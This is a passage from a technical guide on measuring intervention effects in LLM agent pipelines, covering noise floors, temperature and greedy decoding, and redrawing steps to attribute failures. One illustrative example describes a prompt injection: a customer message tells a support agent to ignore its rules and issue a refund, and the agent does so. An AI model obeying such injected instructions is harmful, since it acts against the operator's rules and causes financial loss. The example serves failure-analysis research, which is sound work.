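The opening word is the first difference in half of the pairs in which one run fails and the other succeeds, even though it has no effect on the result. With ten equally likely openings, it would be the first difference in 90% of those pairs. The right-hand column shows why blaming the opening word is a mistake, because it is the first difference just as often when the results agree. The plan is the first difference more often when the results differ than when they agree, as expected for a step that affects the result.

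The Adobe analysis has no equivalent of the right-hand column because the experimenters set aside the 25,163 pairs with equivalent answers. If the number of parallel searches was also the first difference in about 20% of those pairs, it has no relation to whether the answers differ. Even a clear contrast between the columns would not give the size of the effect. Estimating that requires intervening on the step itself, for example by sampling it again.

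Bjarnason and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from a single pair of runs. Two runs of Qwen3-32B on a bug in Django, a web framework, produced the same first 93 tokens. One then continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run searched a single file and failed, while the second searched a whole directory and succeeded. Bjarnason and colleagues attribute the opposite outcomes to the difference in wording. But the failing run had found the correct file, and it failed because it later inserted the new code in the wrong place. Each run might have had the same outcome with the other phrase.

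First differences also tend to come too early to distinguish good runs from bad ones. In one agent that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, the first differing token had a median position of 5. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) finds that 60% of first differences occur within the first two steps of a tool-using pipeline, and it recommends monitoring those steps on the grounds that they capture 60% of the variation in behaviour. But a count of where runs first differ doesn't measure how much of the later variation those steps produce.

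Evidence is mixed on whether early differences between runs predict failure. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) ran four models ten times on each of 200 questions that require several searches. Llama 3.1 70B was 71.7% accurate on questions where its runs diverged early and 85.8% accurate where they diverged late. But question difficulty could cause both early divergence and wrong answers, and Mehta says the data cannot establish causality. On a subset of 100 questions, agreement between runs at the second step barely predicted whether the majority answer was correct. The probability that a correctly answered question showed more agreement than a wrongly answered one ranged from 0.49 to 0.60 across models, where 0.5 is chance.

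*Capable but Unreliable* (2026) tests the idea that one early wrong tool call sends a run off course. It finds almost no correlation between success and when a run first leaves the task's standard sequence of calls (r = −0.02, p = 0.61). *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) estimates the chance of success from successive points in a run. On one coding task, it places the decisive step at the very start of one run and at step 66 of 100 in another. Each estimate rests on few rollouts, so the exact positions are uncertain, but the results don't support a general rule that the earliest difference decides the outcome.

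### The no-change comparison

Repeated runs can also show how large a difference sampling alone produces. As in a permutation test, the experimenter repeatedly splits rollouts at random into two sets, but all the rollouts come from the unchanged pipeline and each set is the size of a planned arm. The spread of the differences between the two sets is the noise floor, and an estimated effect well within it is no evidence that an intervention did anything.

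In the running example, the original pipeline fails 24% of the time. With 100 rollouts in each set, the standard deviation of the apparent effect is √(2 × 0.1824/100), or about 0.060, so 95% of splits give a value between −0.118 and +0.118. The true effect of the edited instruction, −0.105, falls inside this range. With 213 rollouts per set, the range narrows to ±0.081 and the true effect falls outside it. One split is not enough to estimate the noise, because it might give a difference of 0.01 and make the noise look much smaller than it is.

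For a simple failure rate, the standard-error formula gives the same answer without any splitting. The no-change comparison is more useful when no simple formula exists, such as when a language model scores the outcomes or the result is a distance between distributions. Sampling error inflates estimated distances, so the experimenter has to look at their typical size as well as their spread. The sets must also be the same size as the planned arms, because sets of 50 overstate the noise in an experiment with 100 rollouts per arm by a factor of about 1.4.

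Random splitting assumes that the rollouts are interchangeable. If an experimenter runs the control arm on Monday and the intervention on Tuesday, and the provider changes its servers overnight, a second control arm collected on Tuesday will reveal the problem, but splitting Monday's rollouts will not. Hosting can substantially change a model's scores. On the AgentLens quality index, which runs from 0 to 100, GLM-5.1 averaged 67.3 on Podivilov and colleagues' own server and scored 60.6 through a commercial service. The gap is about seven times the standard deviation between repeated runs on their own server (0.94).

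When an experiment covers several tasks, the experimenter should divide each task's rollouts equally between the two sets so that neither set contains more of the difficult tasks. On the Adobe questions, the run-to-run standard deviation was at most 0.8 points, so two single passes would usually differ by less than 2.3 points. If the hit rate rose by 2 points between one pass before an edit and one pass after it, the edit might have had no effect.

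Lists of individual tasks that improved or got worse need the same check. Pairs of the five unchanged AgentLens runs differed on an average of 8.2 of the 32 cases. A developer who compares one run before an edit with one run after it should therefore expect about four cases to start failing and four to start passing even if the edit has no effect.

The gap between the best and worst run is a poor substitute for the noise floor, because it grows with the number of runs. In ten identical passes over a coding benchmark, Bjarnason and colleagues observed gaps of 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the configuration. The standard deviation does not grow with the number of runs, but a few runs give a poor estimate of it. If the AgentLens scores are normally distributed, five runs with an observed standard deviation of 0.94 are compatible with a true value from 0.56 to 2.7. The noise floor for a comparison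 of two single runs could then be anywhere from ±1.6 to ±7.5 points.

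## What temperature and greedy decoding do to the estimated effect

Experimenters often lower the temperature or switch to greedy decoding to reduce the variation between repeated runs of the same pipeline. Either step also changes how often each plan and each result occurs, so the experiment measures the effect in a different pipeline from the one that samples at temperature 1. Sometimes the two effects are almost equal, but in other cases greedy decoding hides a real effect or turns a negligible one into a complete reversal.

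### How temperature changes the probabilities

A sampler applies temperature by dividing every logit by T before the softmax. The probability pᵢ of option i at temperature 1 is proportional to exp(zᵢ), where zᵢ is its logit. Dividing the logit by T gives exp(zᵢ/T), which is exp(zᵢ) raised to the power 1/T. The new probability is therefore proportional to pᵢ^(1/T):

p_T(i) = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

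Sampling at temperature T raises the odds between two options to the power 1/T. Odds of 3 to 1 become 9 to 1 at temperature 0.5, and as T approaches 0, the probability of the more likely option approaches 1, however small its lead.

The running example has two choices, the plan and the result, and the simplest calculation applies the formula once to each. At temperature 0.5 this means squaring the probabilities and rescaling them:

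Plan A, original instruction: 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16) = 0.692

Plan A, edited instruction: 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.01) = 0.988

Failure after plan A: 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.81) = 0.012

Failure after plan B: 0.2025 / (0.2025 + 0.3025) = 0.401

The failure rate is then 0.692 × 0.012 + 0.308 × 0.401 = 0.132 with the original instruction and 0.017 with the edited one, a fall of 0.115 instead of 0.105. Other temperatures give other answers:

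| Temperature of both models | Original failure rate | Edited failure rate | Fall | Share of failures removed | Rollouts per arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.351 | 0.306 | 0.045 | 13% | 1,700 |
| 1 | 0.240 | 0.135 | 0.105 | 44% | 213 |
| 0.7 | 0.181 | 0.058 | 0.123 | 68% | 105 |
| 0.5 | 0.132 | 0.017 | 0.115 | 87% | 78 |
| 0.25 | 0.051 | 0.0002 | 0.051 | over 99% | 147 |
| Greedy | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | – |

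The last column uses the earlier sample-size formula with 80% power, and its figures for the lowest temperatures are rough because one arm has almost no failures. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 reduces the number of rollouts needed by nearly two thirds. However, the edit removes 87% of failures at 0.5 and only 44% at 1, so an operator who runs the experiment at 0.5 and deploys the pipeline at 1 would overestimate the edit's benefit. Running more rollouts at 0.5 would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't correct this error.

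Low temperatures are especially misleading about rare failures. A failure with a probability of 1% at temperature 1 has a probability of about 0.01% at temperature 0.5, so an experimenter would probably not see it in a thousand rollouts at the lower setting.

### How greedy decoding hides and invents effects

In the running example, the edit raises the probability that the planner chooses plan A from 0.6 to 0.9. Plan A is the more likely plan with both instructions, so under greedy decoding the planner always chooses it. The executor then always succeeds, because success is its more likely result after either plan. Both arms therefore succeed every time, and the measured effect is zero.

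With slightly different numbers, greedy decoding makes the opposite error and exaggerates the effect. Suppose that plan B fails with probability 0.55, plan A still fails with probability 0.10, and an intervention raises the share of plan B from 0.49 to 0.51. At temperature 1, the failure rate rises by 0.02 × 0.45 = 0.009, from 0.3205 to 0.3295. Under greedy decoding, the planner switches from plan A to plan B, and the executor fails instead of succeeding. The measured effect is 1, about 110 times the true effect at temperature 1. Detecting a change of 0.009 would take more than 42,000 sampled rollouts per arm, whereas one greedy run per arm appears to be enough.

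For one task with a yes-or-no outcome, greedy decoding can only give an effect of −1, 0 or +1. The result depends on how close the original choice was to a tie as well as on the strength of the intervention.

These errors may cancel when an experimenter averages over many tasks. For example, an intervention might add 0.02 to the probability of failure on every task. If the original probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this pushes about 2% of tasks past one half, and the greedy average rises by the correct 0.02. But the greedy average doesn't change if the probabilities are all near 0.3, and it rises by 1 if they are all just below 0.5. The experimenter can't tell which case applies from the greedy results alone, because they don't show how close each choice was.

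Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, report that greedy decoding is the most common setting in tests of whether models resist attempts to extract harmful answers. They object that deployed chatbots sample their answers, and that a model that looks safe under greedy decoding may still produce harmful text in a significant fraction of sampled answers. They add that greedy decoding rules out the usual way to reduce noise, averaging over more samples.

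### Separate temperatures upstream and downstream

In the running example, the effect is the change in the share of plan A multiplied by the difference between the two plans' failure rates. The planner's temperature alters only the change in share, and the executor's temperature alters only the difference in failure rates, so one setting can increase the effect while the other decreases it.

| Fall in the failure rate | Executor at 1 | Executor at 0.5 | Greedy executor |
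|---|---|---|---|
| Planner at 1 | 0.105 | 0.117 | 0 |
| Planner at 0.5 | 0.103 | 0.115 | 0 |
| Greedy planner | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Lowering the planner's temperature to 0.5 makes the effect slightly smaller, because plan A was already the most likely choice and its probability rises more in the original arm than in the edited one. Lowering the executor's temperature makes the effect larger, because plan A then almost never fails, while plan B still fails 40% of the time.

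A greedy executor can increase the effect instead of removing it. In the second example, plan B fails with probability 0.55, so a greedy executor fails after every plan B and succeeds after every plan A. If the planner samples at temperature 1, the intervention then raises the failure rate by the full 0.02 instead of 0.009. Reporting a single temperature for a whole pipeline therefore omits information that readers need, unless every model used that temperature.

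### Token-by-token sampling

These calculations treat a whole plan as one choice, but a real sampler applies the temperature to each token in turn, so the outcome depends on how many ways each plan can be worded.

Suppose that plan A can begin with any of three equally likely words, while plan B always begins with the same word. Under the original instruction, each opening of plan A has a probability of 0.2 and the opening of plan B has 0.4, so a greedy planner now writes plan B, although plan A is more likely overall. After the edit, each opening of plan A has a probability of 0.3 and the opening of plan B has 0.1, so the greedy planner writes plan A. If the executor samples at temperature 1, the failure rate falls by 0.35, from 0.45 to 0.10, compared with a fall of 0 in the table above. Yet a planner that samples at temperature 1 still chooses plan A with probability 0.6 before the edit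 and 0.9 after it.

With both models at an intermediate temperature of 0.5, the share of plan A rises from 0.43 to 0.96 and the failure rate falls by 0.21, nearly twice the 0.115 in the simpler calculation. Knowing how often each plan occurs at one temperature is therefore not enough to predict the effect at another, and the experimenter has to run the pipeline at the temperature of interest.

### Coding agents at two temperatures

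Bjarnason and colleagues measured how temperature changes results. They tested three models in two scaffolds, the programs that give a model its tools and return the tools' output to it. Each model ran at the temperature its developers recommend and at temperature 0. Each of the twelve combinations made ten passes through the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs that uses automated tests to decide whether a fix works. This produced 60,000 runs with 1.88 million tool calls. A single model makes all the calls in each run, so there is no separate planner and executor, but each call reads the text that earlier calls produced.

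| Model (recommended temperature) | Scaffold | Solved at recommended temperature | Solved at temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (0.6) | nano-agent | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| Qwen3-32B (0.6) | R2E-Gym | 23.9% | 22.3% |
| DeepSWE-preview (1.0) | nano-agent | 31.4% | 20.4% |
| DeepSWE-preview (1.0) | R2E-Gym | 34.4% | 19.2% |
| Devstral-2 (0.2) | nano-agent | 63.5% | 63.8% |
| Devstral-2 (0.2) | R2E-Gym | 34.9% | 35.4% |

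Switching to greedy decoding lowered DeepSWE-preview's solve rate by 11 points in one scaffold and 15 in the other, but barely changed Devstral-2's. Devstral-2 had less room to change because its recommended temperature of 0.2 is already close to greedy decoding. It turns a 60:40 split at temperature 1 into roughly 88:12. Bjarnason and colleagues conclude that random exploration helps DeepSWE-preview solve problems. That may be right, but solve rates alone can't rule out other explanations, such as greedy decoding making the model repeat itself.

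In the same figures, the effect of moving DeepSWE-preview from nano-agent to R2E-Gym depends on temperature. The move raises the solve rate by 3.0 points at temperature 1.0 but lowers it by 1.2 at temperature 0. With ten passes in each condition, the standard error of each difference is about 0.6 points. The fall at temperature 0 is therefore only borderline significant, but the 4.2-point gap between the two effects is about five times its own standard error. For Devstral-2, the same change of scaffold lowers the solve rate by 28.6 points at temperature 0.2 and 28.4 at temperature 0, so temperature makes no visible difference.

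Replacing the model gives a clearer reversal. DeepSWE-preview is a version of Qwen3-32B with further training for coding agents. In R2E-Gym, substituting it for Qwen3-32B raises the solve rate by 10.5 points when each model runs at its recommended temperature and lowers it by 3.1 points when both run at 0. The drop at temperature 0 is about four standard errors from zero. The first comparison also raises the temperature from 0.6 to 1.0, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the extra training, but it matches the choice facing a developer who follows both recommendations.

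Temperature 0 did not make the agents more consistent either. The standard deviation between passes ranged from 0.7 to 1.5 points at the recommended temperatures and from 1.0 to 1.8 at temperature 0, and the expected reduction did not appear in any of the six pairs. Ten passes give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, so the increases may be chance. At the largest standard deviation, 1.8 points at temperature 0, detecting a two-point improvement takes 13 passes per agent and a one-point improvement takes 51, each about 40% more than at the median.

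Retries also show that greedy runs of the same task can have different outcomes. At temperature 0, Devstral-2 in R2E-Gym solved 35.4% of tasks on one attempt, but about 60% at least once in five attempts.

Lowering the temperature delayed the point where two runs first differed. In nano-agent, the median position of the first differing token moved from 5 to 56 for DeepSWE-preview and from 9 to 32 for Qwen3-32B. These positions are still very early in a long run. The two Django runs described earlier, which ended in opposite results, both used temperature 0.

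OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training and that some of the tests reject correct solutions. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, rated the benchmark as flawed in September 2026. The solve rates above are thus poor evidence of how well these models program. The comparisons between temperatures are less affected, because every run used the same tasks and tests, so a change in how often an agent passes is real even if passing is weaker evidence of coding ability. The size of the variation might differ on a better benchmark, because a faulty test that rejects every solution, or a problem that a model has memorised, gives the same result each time and makes the agent look more consistent than it is.

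### Evidence that the decoding setting matters little

Other experiments found little difference between greedy decoding and sampling. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) gave language models a list of 300 American airports and asked them to write down the probability that a traveller would choose each destination. The researchers ran their experiments at temperature 0.2 and repeated them at 0. One intervention told the model that the trip was in summer or in winter. The Jensen–Shannon distance between the summer and winter answers, which is zero for identical distributions, averaged 0.311 at temperature 0.2 and 0.354 at 0 across four departure airports. Huang and colleagues give no interval for either average, so the difference might be noise. A description of the traveller produced an average of 17.8 destinations at temperature 0.2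 and 17.6 at 0, but these figures measure the breadth of the answers rather than the effect of changing the description.

This agreement may not carry over to the planner and executor, because the temperatures are close together, as they were for Devstral-2, and because the models wrote out the whole distribution as text. A model that writes "plan A 60%, plan B 40%" conveys the uncertainty even under greedy decoding, whereas a greedy planner that has to pick one plan conveys none. Greedy decoding of the first model would be far less harmful in a pipeline where that model states probabilities and an ordinary program draws from them.

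*SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) gave models 440 unsafe requests and counted how many they fulfilled. For six models, the rate at temperature 0 differed from the rate at 0.7 by between −0.03 and +0.05. The largest difference was for Vicuna-7B, which went from 0.32 to 0.37, but elsewhere the paper gives a rate of 0.35 for the same model without greedy decoding, so part of that difference may be variation between runs. If the intervention is replacing Llama-3-8B with Llama-3-70B, its estimated effect is an increase of 0.13 at both temperatures. Across all pairs of the six models, the difference between two models changes by at most 0.08 from one temperature to the other.

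Averaging over 440 requests probably explains part of this stability. If a model fulfils half of the requests with probability 0.3 and the other half with probability 0.7, its overall rate is 0.5. Greedy decoding turns these probabilities into 0 and 1, an error of 0.3 on every request, but the overall rate is still 0.5. Many requests may also have probabilities already close to 0 or 1, which greedy decoding changes little. The result is good evidence that greedy decoding can preserve an average over many varied tasks, but much weaker evidence about an intervention on one task.

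*EvaLooop* (Fang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) is a closer analogue of a pipeline. In this test, a model writes a program from a description, describes that program in words, and then writes a new program from its own description. The loop continues until a program fails its tests, for at most ten rounds. *EvaLooop* scored models by the average number of rounds they completed and repeated the test for 13 models at temperatures from 0 to 0.8. The ranking hardly changed. The correlation between the models' ranks at temperature 0 and their average ranks at the other settings was 0.974, where 1 means identical order.

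A stable ranking can hide large changes in the size of an effect, however.

| Average rounds completed | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.4 | Temperature 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 7.69 | 7.67 | 7.69 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 7.07 | 7.12 | 7.15 |
| GPT-4o | 7.04 | 7.04 | 6.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.64 | 2.53 | 1.25 |

Replacing GPT-4o with DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct gains 0.03 rounds at temperature 0 and 0.54 at 0.8. The strongest model in the table is unaffected by temperature, while the weakest loses more than half of its score. Fang and colleagues report no error bars, so the smaller differences may be noise. Their design also uses one model at one temperature for both steps, so it can't separate the effects of upstream and downstream temperature.

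### Why temperature 0 does not give identical runs

Shah names two causes of variation at temperature 0, the order of additions and the grouping of requests, which are parts of one mechanism. The order of additions matters because computers store numbers with limited precision. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) gives an example in which (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1.

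According to He and his colleagues, the order of the additions varies mainly because the load on the server changes. To save time, the server processes several requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch influences the order of the additions for each request. A planner's logits can therefore depend slightly on how many other people are using the same server. A more common explanation is that processors working in parallel finish, and therefore add their results, in an unpredictable order. But according to Willison (2025), who quotes the post by He and his colleagues, a typical forward pass usually contains none of the operations for which the finishing order would matter.

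Most of these differences are harmless under greedy decoding, because a tiny change in the logits rarely alters which token is most likely. But it can when two tokens are almost tied, and the two runs then continue from different texts. This is more likely to happen in long outputs. If one token in a thousand is close enough to a tie to change, a text of 2,000 tokens has an 86% chance of containing at least one such token.

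He and his colleagues sent 1,000 identical requests at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. They then replaced some of the server's routines with versions that add numbers in the same order for any batch size, and all 1,000 answers were the same. Willison notes that their published code does this for the small model Qwen3-8B. An experimenter running an open-weight model could use such routines, but a customer of a hosted model can't install them. Running a model privately isn't enough by itself, since Bjarnason and colleagues ran Qwen3-32B and DeepSWE-preview on their own processors and still saw large differences at temperature 0.

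The leftover variation is also a poor replacement for deliberate sampling. Its size depends on other people's traffic, which nobody records. Ten requests sent together at a quiet hour may all return the same output, and ten sent at a busy hour may return a different one, so the runs are not independent draws from a known distribution. A difference in load between the two arms can look like an effect, just as a change of servers can, and alternating between the arms reduces this risk. The problem is worst for nearly tied choices, such as the 0.49 and 0.51 in the second example, where greedy decoding also exaggerates an effect most.

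Some models accept only the provider's default settings, so they can't be run at temperature 0. In 2024, Xie and colleagues had to run OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini at temperature 1 for this reason. If a pipeline combines such a model with one whose temperature is adjustable, making only the adjustable model greedy produces one of the mixed settings in the table of planner and executor temperatures. The effect in that setting may differ from the effects in both the fully sampled and the fully greedy pipeline.

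### When greedy decoding is defensible

If the deployed pipeline uses greedy decoding, the experiment should too, so that it estimates the effect users will experience. Fang and colleagues used greedy decoding in their main experiments because sampling brought no measurable gain in performance and greedy decoding is easier to reproduce. *Diagnosis Is Not Prescription* also ran part of its experiment on the four-call retail agent at temperature 0, and those results apply to an agent that runs at that setting. A greedy pipeline still needs several runs per task to measure how much variation the server adds. Beyond that, most of the budget should go to more tasks, since repeating a greedy run on the same task often returns the same text and adds little information about the average effect.

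Greedy decoding is also useful for debugging, such as reproducing a crash, checking that the executor can read the planner's format, or confirming that an edited instruction reaches the planner. To check an edit, the developer can run the old instruction twice and the new one once. If the two old runs match and the new one differs, the edit has probably reached the planner. If all three match, the edit may not have reached it, or may have shifted its probabilities without changing the most likely token at any position. The developer can find out which by printing the exact prompt the planner received. If the edit is there, measuring its effect requires sampled rollouts.

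## Redrawing one step and running the rest again

The first difference between two runs may be unrelated to why one of them failed. To find out whether a particular step mattered, an experimenter can redraw it, which means keeping everything before it (the prefix) fixed and sampling the step again from the same model. The pipeline then continues from the new text to a new outcome, and the experimenter repeats this many times.

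Shah wrote Causal Agent Replay, an open-source program, to apply this method to failed agent runs. In one example, a message tells a customer-support agent to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, calls the refund tool and writes a polite confirmation. The tool call moves the money, but the agent made the decision one step earlier. Asking a language model to read the transcript and name the responsible step rarely works. According to Shah, the best accuracy on Who&When, a benchmark for this task, is about 14%.

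### From one recorded failure to a failure rate

To redraw step k, the program restores the system prompt, tool descriptions and full message history exactly as they were when the agent took that step. It reuses the recorded earlier steps instead of generating them again, because the outputs of hosted models can vary even at temperature 0. The model then writes step k again, and the agent continues until it finishes. After K such rollouts, the program compares their failure rate with the recorded failure. It gives a Wilson interval for the failure rate and a bootstrap interval for the difference. For the bootstrap, it draws K outcomes at random from the K observed ones, with repeats allowed, and recomputes the difference. It does this thousands of times to show how much the estimate would vary.

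Restoring the messages doesn't undo the original run's changes to the outside world. If that run deleted a file, the file is still missing when the redrawn run starts. Shah excludes tools with real side effects and demonstrates the method with mock tools that return reproducible results.

Let V(prefix) be the probability that a run fails if it continues from a given prefix. Redrawing step k means continuing from the prefix through step k − 1, so the failure rate after the redraw is V(prefix through k − 1). Suppose a run of the planner and executor, with the original instruction, drew plan B and failed. If the experimenter redraws the plan, the run starts afresh and fails 24% of the time. If the experimenter keeps plan B and redraws only the executor's work, the run fails 45% of the time. The recorded failure counts as 1, so redrawing the plan lowers the failure rate by 0.76 and redrawing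 only the executor's work lowers it by 0.55.

The failure rate falls in both cases only because the experimenter started from a run that had failed. Redrawing the plan in every run would leave the pipeline's failure rate at 24%, because the planner and its prompt are the same as before.

Redrawing also can't reveal a cause that lies in the input. If the support agent always obeyed the instruction to issue a refund, every redraw of every step would end in a refund and every estimated effect would be zero, even though the customer's message caused the failure. The experimenter has to edit the message to discover that.

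### Redrawing an early step redraws the later ones too

In a hypothetical three-step run, only step 2 affects the outcome. Step 2 goes wrong 30% of the time, and the run fails whenever it does. An experimenter starts from a failed run and redraws each step in turn.

| Step | Failure rate after redrawing it | Fall from the recorded failure | V(prefix through k) − V(prefix through k − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
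| 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Redrawing step 1 lowers the failure rate as much as redrawing step 2, although step 1 has no effect on anything. This happens because the run continues from the new step 1 and so draws a new step 2 as well. More rollouts don't help distinguish the two steps, because the true reduction is 0.7 for both.

To fix this, Shah blames the latest step whose interval excludes zero, called the point of commitment. Redrawing a later step no longer rescues the run. In the example, the rule correctly picks step 2.

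The rule becomes unreliable when a late step can occasionally rescue a run. Suppose step 3 repairs the damage from a bad step 2 in one run out of 20, so the other 95% fail. Redrawing step 3 20 times then produces one rescue on average. A percentile bootstrap interval, the simplest kind, excludes zero only if fewer than 2.5% of its artificial samples contain no rescue. With either 20 or 100 redraws, this takes at least four rescues. The chance of getting at least four is under 2% with 20 redraws, 74% with 100 and 99% with 200. An experimenter will therefore almost always blame step 2 with 20 redraws, but usually blame step 3 with 100 or more.

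The choice of interval matters too. The Wilson interval for the rescue rate excludes zero once there is at least one rescue, which happens 64% of the time at K = 20. If the scoring is reliable, one rescue is conclusive, because a run that is certain to fail can't succeed even once. But this makes the rule less useful, because with enough rollouts it always selects the last step that could have changed the outcome, however unlikely the change. In the planner example, it attributes every failure to the executor, including those after plan B, which makes failure four and a half times as likely as plan A does.

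Scoring errors can make the answer an even later step. If a language model judges the outcomes and mistakes one failure in 20 for a success, redrawing a step after the point of commitment will appear to rescue 5% of runs. Shah notes that such judges add noise and prefers outcomes that fixed rules can score.

An experimenter who wants to keep the rule could set a minimum rescue rate in advance, such as 20%, and choose the latest step whose rate reaches it. More rollouts would then make the answer more reliable instead of moving it to a later step.

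### Differences between successive prefixes

The last column of the table avoids the problem by comparing the failure rate just after a step with the rate just before it:

effect of step k = V(prefix through k) − V(prefix through k − 1)

Both rates include the randomness of all the later steps, so the difference for an irrelevant step 1 is zero. If step 3 can rescue one run in 20, the three differences are 0, 0.665 and 0.05. They add up to 1 − V(empty prefix), which is the recorded failure, counted as 1, minus the pipeline's ordinary failure rate. The budget affects the precision of the estimates but not the true differences.

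This calculation needs no extra rollouts, because redrawing each step already estimates the failure rate for every prefix. But its estimates are noisier, because each is the difference between two uncertain rates. With 100 rollouts per prefix and a failure rate near 0.3, a step with no effect can easily appear to raise or lower the failure rate by 0.13. Neighbouring estimates also share a set of rollouts, so if the estimated failure rate after step 1 is too high by chance, step 1 looks more harmful than it is and step 2 looks less harmful.

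In the running example, the failed run with plan B has differences of 0.45 − 0.24 = 0.21 for the plan and 1 − 0.45 = 0.55 for the executor's work. In a run that drew plan A and failed anyway, the differences are −0.14 and 0.90. The negative number is correct because plan A was the better choice and the executor then had bad luck. The fall in failure probability after redrawing the plan is 0.76 in both runs, so it can't distinguish them.

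The difference compares the text the model wrote with what it writes on average at that point. The 0.21 for plan B is smaller than the gap of 0.35 between the two plans because 40% of redraws produce plan B again. If the planner chose plan B 98% of the time, the difference would be 0.02 × 0.35 = 0.007. A small difference can therefore mean that the step doesn't matter, or that the model nearly always writes the same thing there.

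### Failures that need two bad steps

Some failures happen only if two steps go wrong together. Suppose that step 1 and step 2 are each bad with probability 0.3, independently, and the run fails only if both are bad. In a failed run, the failure rate depends on which of the two bad steps the experimenter keeps, while redrawing the other:

| Steps kept as recorded | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 |
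| Step 1 only | 0.3 |
| Step 2 only | 0.3 |
| Both | 1 |

The successive prefix differences are 0.21 for step 1 and 0.70 for step 2, although the two steps play identical roles. Step 2 is assigned more of the failure only because the failure becomes certain there. The falls after redrawing are 0.91 and 0.70, which add up to 1.61 and so count part of the failure twice.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors, removes the dependence on order. It adds the steps to the kept set in every possible order and averages the increase in the failure rate from adding each step. Keeping step 1 first raises the rate from 0.09 to 0.3, an increase of 0.21. Keeping it after step 2 raises the rate from 0.3 to 1, an increase of 0.70. Step 1's Shapley value is therefore (0.21 + 0.70) / 2 = 0.455. Step 2 has the same value, and the two add up to 0.91, which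 is the recorded failure, counted as 1, minus the ordinary failure rate of 0.09.

Shah tested the program on an artificial system of this kind with a third, irrelevant step. The estimates were 0.44, 0.45 and about 0, with a total of 0.909. The first two are close to the correct 0.455. The total is nearly perfect, but an estimator could get it right and still divide it wrongly among the steps, because the increases within each order always add up to 1 minus the ordinary failure rate.

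With many steps there are too many orders to try, so the program samples some at random and pairs each with its reverse, which puts the early steps of one order late in the other. Each time the same set of kept steps comes up, the program runs new rollouts. If it reused the earlier estimate, the repeated values would agree exactly and the interval would be far too narrow. For a run of 20 steps, 50 orders with 20 rollouts per set take 20,000 rollouts, whereas 100 rollouts for each of the 20 prefixes take 2,000.

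Pipelines in which one step responds to another pose a more basic difficulty. Calculating Shapley values for the planner and executor requires keeping the executor's recorded text while redrawing the plan. If the new plan is A, the executor receives plan A but carries out plan B, which would hardly ever happen in the pipeline. With the recorded text, the run fails whatever the plan is, so the calculation assigns the planner only half of its prefix difference of 0.21. This conflict can't occur in the artificial system because its steps are independent.

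Shah's other test used an artificial run of three steps in which only the middle one mattered, and the program correctly identified it. Such tests are useful because the right answer is known, whereas nobody can check a plausible explanation of an actual failure in the same way. But these tests show only that the estimators work when the steps behave as the formulas assume. They don't show how often the program finds the responsible step in a real agent's run, where later steps may correct an earlier mistake.

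### Redrawing sentences in one model's reasoning

The largest experiments with redrawing use a single model and treat each sentence of its written reasoning as a step. *Thought Anchors* examines DeepSeek R1-Distill Qwen-14B on ten mathematics problems that the model solves between 25% and 75% of the time. The researchers took one correct and one incorrect solution to each problem. The solutions averaged 144 sentences, and the researchers ran 100 rollouts from every sentence at temperature 0.6, for a total of nearly 290,000.

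In one problem, the model has to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first heads toward 20, the wrong answer, and its chance of finishing with the right one falls steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12. At sentence 13 it introduces a plan to convert the number to decimal first, and its chance of reaching 19, the correct answer, rises sharply. Forcing the model to answer immediately after each sentence misses this rise, because at sentence 13 the model has a method but still needs the rest of its reasoning to carry it out.

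Such a jump has to be large to stand out in a long solution. If the success rate stays near 50% throughout, the difference between neighbouring prefixes has a standard error of 0.07. The largest of about 144 differences will then typically be around 0.20 by chance alone.

*Thought Anchors* selects the redraws that differ in meaning from the original sentence by using a separate model to turn each sentence into a vector. A redraw counts as different if the cosine similarity between its vector and the original's is below 0.8. In the planner example, this filter would discard the redraws that produce plan B again and recover the full gap of 0.35. The threshold is the median similarity over all redraws, so about half of them count as different whether or not a reader would agree.

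*Thought Anchors* warns that the unfiltered measure may overestimate the importance of sentences whose redraws are mostly similar. It seems more likely to underestimate their importance. If similar redraws lead to the same answers as the original sentence, including them can only bring the two true distributions closer together. In the planner example, the KL divergence is 0.29 with the filter and 0.09 without it. The paper also cautions that estimates become unreliable when fewer than about ten rollouts remain after filtering.

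Sentences that make a plan or express doubt mattered more than those that recall facts or perform calculations. The smaller model R1-Distill-Llama-8B showed a similar pattern on the same problems. The upward bias of estimated KL divergences doesn't explain this result, because it should raise the estimates more for calculation sentences, which have fewer redraws that differ in meaning.

The outcome can be an intermediate step as well as the final answer. *Thought Anchors* also measures how much a sentence changes the probability that a later one appears. In a problem about page numbers, for example, a sentence stating a plan to count the 4s in the units place raises the probability of "Starting with the 4's" by 0.39. In a pipeline, an experimenter could use the same method to measure how much a sentence in the planner's reasoning changes the probability that the planner sends plan B.

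These are total effects, which include everything the sentence changes along the way. To isolate direct effects, the researchers stopped the model from attending to one sentence and measured how its predictions for each later sentence changed. The two methods agreed only weakly, with an average rank correlation of 0.20, rising to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. They measure different things, so some disagreement is expected. Like activation patching, blocking attention works only within one model.

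### Content that returns after a redraw

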